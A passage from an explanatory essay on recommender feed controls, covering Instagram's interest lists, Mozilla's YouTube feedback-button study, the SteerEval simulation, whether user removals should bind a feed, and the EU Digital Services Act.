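Ruth started from a list of inferred interests, which could influence her in two ways. She might accept a doubtful entry because it was already there, much as people's ratings shift towards a rating they are shown. The list might also affect what she thought of adding. If it contained six sports, she might think of a seventh before she thought of horror.

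Guo and colleagues asked 393 users to judge the interests on their lists, and users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 entries accurate. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how readily users would accept a wrong entry, since a label such as "travel" or "comedy" suits nearly everyone. Meta could measure this by secretly adding a few topics from strangers' lists. The 88.5% would be impressive if users accepted only 10% of the added topics, but much less so if they accepted 70%.

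The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how many interests are missing. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues compared inferred profiles with reference lists written by a language model. When they required at least three past events to support each interest, the share of inferred interests that matched the reference rose from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the share of reference interests that the profiles included fell from 46.2% to 28.7%. The stricter rule drops interests with little viewing history, so a topic that the feed has seldom shown, such as horror in Ruth's case, may be missing from the list too.

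The entries that users rejected are some evidence that behaviour can mislead. In 41% of rejections, users said they had viewed such content without being interested in it, and in another 29% they said their interest had been temporary. Content viewed without interest therefore makes up about 5% of all entries on the lists, from which the system had removed its weakest guesses.

Other parts of the display could change what people ask for. On Instagram, tapping an interest brings up examples of matching videos, as Social Media Today reported when the control reached all American users. Three silly examples under "horror" might persuade Ruth to remove a topic she loves. The system could also misunderstand what she types, for example by recording "nothing too gory" as a request for less horror. Trattner suggests that services explain how they have interpreted a request and let the user correct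 the interpretation. That would catch obvious mistakes, though some people will probably accept a paraphrase that is only roughly right.

These effects of the display are inferred from research on ratings and surveys, not measured in feed controls. A service could measure the list's effect by asking a random half of users to type what they want before they see the list. If the users who saw the list first asked for noticeably different things, the list would be the cause.

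### Tests of whether instructions work

Even a clearly stated preference is of little use if the feed doesn't change. *Does this button work?* (2022), a Mozilla Foundation study by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky, tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons change what it recommends. It used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Volunteers were randomly assigned to groups, and a click sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none, depending on the group. The researchers compared how often YouTube later recommended videos similar to the rejected ones in each group.

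| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the most effective button prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations. Volunteers for a Mozilla study may not be typical YouTube users, but random assignment makes the comparison between buttons fair. The results are dated, since they describe YouTube in 2021 and 2022, and the study did not test typed instructions.

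#### Simulated requests for films

In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested typed instructions in a simulation. A language model wrote a short profile of a MovieLens user from 50 films they had rated. The researchers then added a sentence asking for more or less of something, and a recommender ranked 100 films, half of which matched the request. The requests covered 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as whether a dog dies. Ten users per topic gave 940 tests of "more" and 940 of "less".

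Zhou and colleagues measured the chance that a matching film ranked above a non-matching one. With 50 films of each kind, a change of 0.02 in that chance means that matching films moved by an average of one place. Converted in this way, the results for their standard recommender, in which a language model scores each film, were:

| Topics | Places gained after "more" | Places lost after "less" |
|---|---|---|
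| Genres | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Content warnings | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| All topics | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| All topics, with matching films labelled | 6.5 | 8.4 |

The rankings usually moved in the right direction, but not far. If a user asked to avoid films in which a dog dies, those films would have dropped by about a twentieth of a place. The last row suggests this was because the recommender normally had only each film's title and a short description, which seldom mention whether a dog dies. When the researchers told it which films matched, requests to see less of something became more than six times as effective.

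A recommender that uses less compute compares the profile's text with each film's description. When users asked it for less of a topic, the matching films rose by 2.4 places. If Ruth complained about romances, for example, this system would give her more of them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, even a negative one, makes the profile more similar to films about it.

More forceful requests also moved the rankings further, so two people with the same wish could get different feeds if one wrote more emphatically. Some requests had almost no effect. The researchers dropped another 53 content warnings because the language model had often refused to add them to a profile or had misunderstood them. Refusals were especially common for requests to see more prejudice or graphic imagery, and for some mental health topics.

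The simulation used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Newer models are probably more accurate about films and better at following instructions. The simulation had no live users and didn't test whether the effect of a request lasts.

#### Requests on Instagram

Guo and colleagues measured how often real requests on Instagram led to matching videos. Among people who went on to watch more than ten videos, an average of 79.6% of the interests they added got at least one match later the same day. A separate model classified 87.2% of the videos counted as matches as on topic.

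Some of those videos would have appeared anyway. To find out how many, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of the system with parts switched off.

| Part switched off, in order | Fall in the share of new interests with a match that day |
|---|---|
| Boosts in the ranking | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved places near the top | 11.1 percentage points |
| Extra searches for matching videos | 13.7 percentage points |
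| Everything | 33.5 percentage points |

If the full system delivers a match for about 80% of new interests, roughly 46% would have got one without any help. The comparison is approximate because the experiment used a slightly narrower definition of a match, but it still shows that typed wishes changed what people saw. The largest share of the improvement on Instagram came from finding videos that would not otherwise have been on the list, which simulations like SteerEval can't capture because they only reorder a fixed list.

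One matching video in a day is an easy standard to meet, but most people got more than that. Matching videos made up at least 5% of recommendations for 82.6% of eligible users with at least one added interest.

Reactions to the matching videos are harder to interpret. People liked 11.55% of them, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. They also gave 6.4 positive responses through the content controls for every negative one, compared with about three for other videos. But they skipped the matching videos within three seconds slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each.

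People's explicit feedback favoured the videos they had asked for, while their viewing favoured the others. They may have asked for things they admire more than they enjoy, like the Netflix members who gave documentaries five stars. The system may have found less suitable videos for interests it knew little about. Or people may have liked the videos partly to be consistent with their requests. The comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't separate these explanations.

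The results for removals are less complete. Instagram already filtered out videos in the categories that people had removed. In a randomised test, Guo and colleagues also moved similar videos down the ranking. The share of removed interests that reappeared was 11.8% lower on the same day and 24.0% lower at 28 days. These reductions are relative, so if half of the removed interests had reappeared at 28 days with the filter alone, 38% would still have reappeared with the ranking change added. The paper's figures show that some removed interests return, but not what share.

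### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

Suppose Ruth removes celebrity gossip from her interests and then watches three gossip videos that still appear in her feed. The service has to decide whether to keep following her instruction or treat her viewing as a sign that she has changed her mind.

Trattner argues that a user's instruction should be binding. He imagines someone who spends two weeks reading everything they can find about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing material about the illness. Deliberately removing a topic is a much less ambiguous signal than watch time, which can reflect fear as easily as enjoyment. Trattner therefore wants a removal or pause to last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. He would let the service adjust how it applies softer requests to "show less"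 based on later behaviour, provided it makes that clear.

The two-selves model strengthens his case. If gossip appeals to Ruth's impulsive self, she will watch it whenever it appears, which may be why she removed it. A control that stops working when she watches would fail the people who most need it. Her viewing is also poor evidence that she changed her mind, because she would not have seen the videos if the removal had worked.

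Meta's public descriptions are closer to treating an instruction as one signal among many. Meta's *User Control* describes the company's controls as helping people to "inform" their experience, and Trattner notes that Meta says it combines typed instructions with existing signals. There are good arguments for this approach:

- Tastes change, and people forget their settings. Someone who removes football after a painful defeat may be following every match by the next season.
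- Systems misclassify posts. A strict ban on disaster videos could hide a flood warning from a local newspaper.
- An instruction is also a report, with the weaknesses of other reports. It may reflect a passing mood or the list on the screen, and a statistician would not normally let one noisy observation outweigh hundreds of others.

Ruth's instruction is not only evidence about her taste but also a decision about what the service may show her, so the last argument is not decisive. Similarly, a party guest who asks the host to take the potato chips away is making a request, not predicting how many they would eat. If the host brings the bowl back because the guest keeps looking at it, the host has misunderstood the request.

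The other two arguments concern how to carry out a removal, and a service can address them without letting passive viewing cancel it. A time limit reduces the harm from forgotten settings, although Threads' maximum of seven days means someone who wants a topic gone for good has to keep asking. The service could also ask the user before lifting a removal, or treat a search for the topic as stronger evidence of interest than watching what the feed supplied. To limit misclassification, Trattner would exempt search results and accounts the person follows from the ban unless the person says otherwise.

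Meta's system already does one thing Trattner recommends. Guo and colleagues write that a stored removal overrides later inferences until the user changes it, so watching gossip should not put it back on Ruth's list. But some removed interests still reappear in the feed itself. Trattner calls for tests of whether excluded topics return before the agreed time. Mozilla's experiment suggests that outsiders could run such tests without a company's help.

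### What the Digital Services Act requires

European law requires some user control over recommendations but doesn't settle the dispute. According to Trattner's summary of the EU's Digital Services Act, Article 27 requires covered platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to choose and change their preferred one directly. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling.

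A feed without profiling would stop Instagram from inferring that Ruth likes gossip, but it would also discard what the service has learned about her other tastes. Neither article creates a general right to reset a feed. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend complete and permanent resets, along with feedback controls that have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when assessing whether platforms comply with the Act's duties to protect minors.
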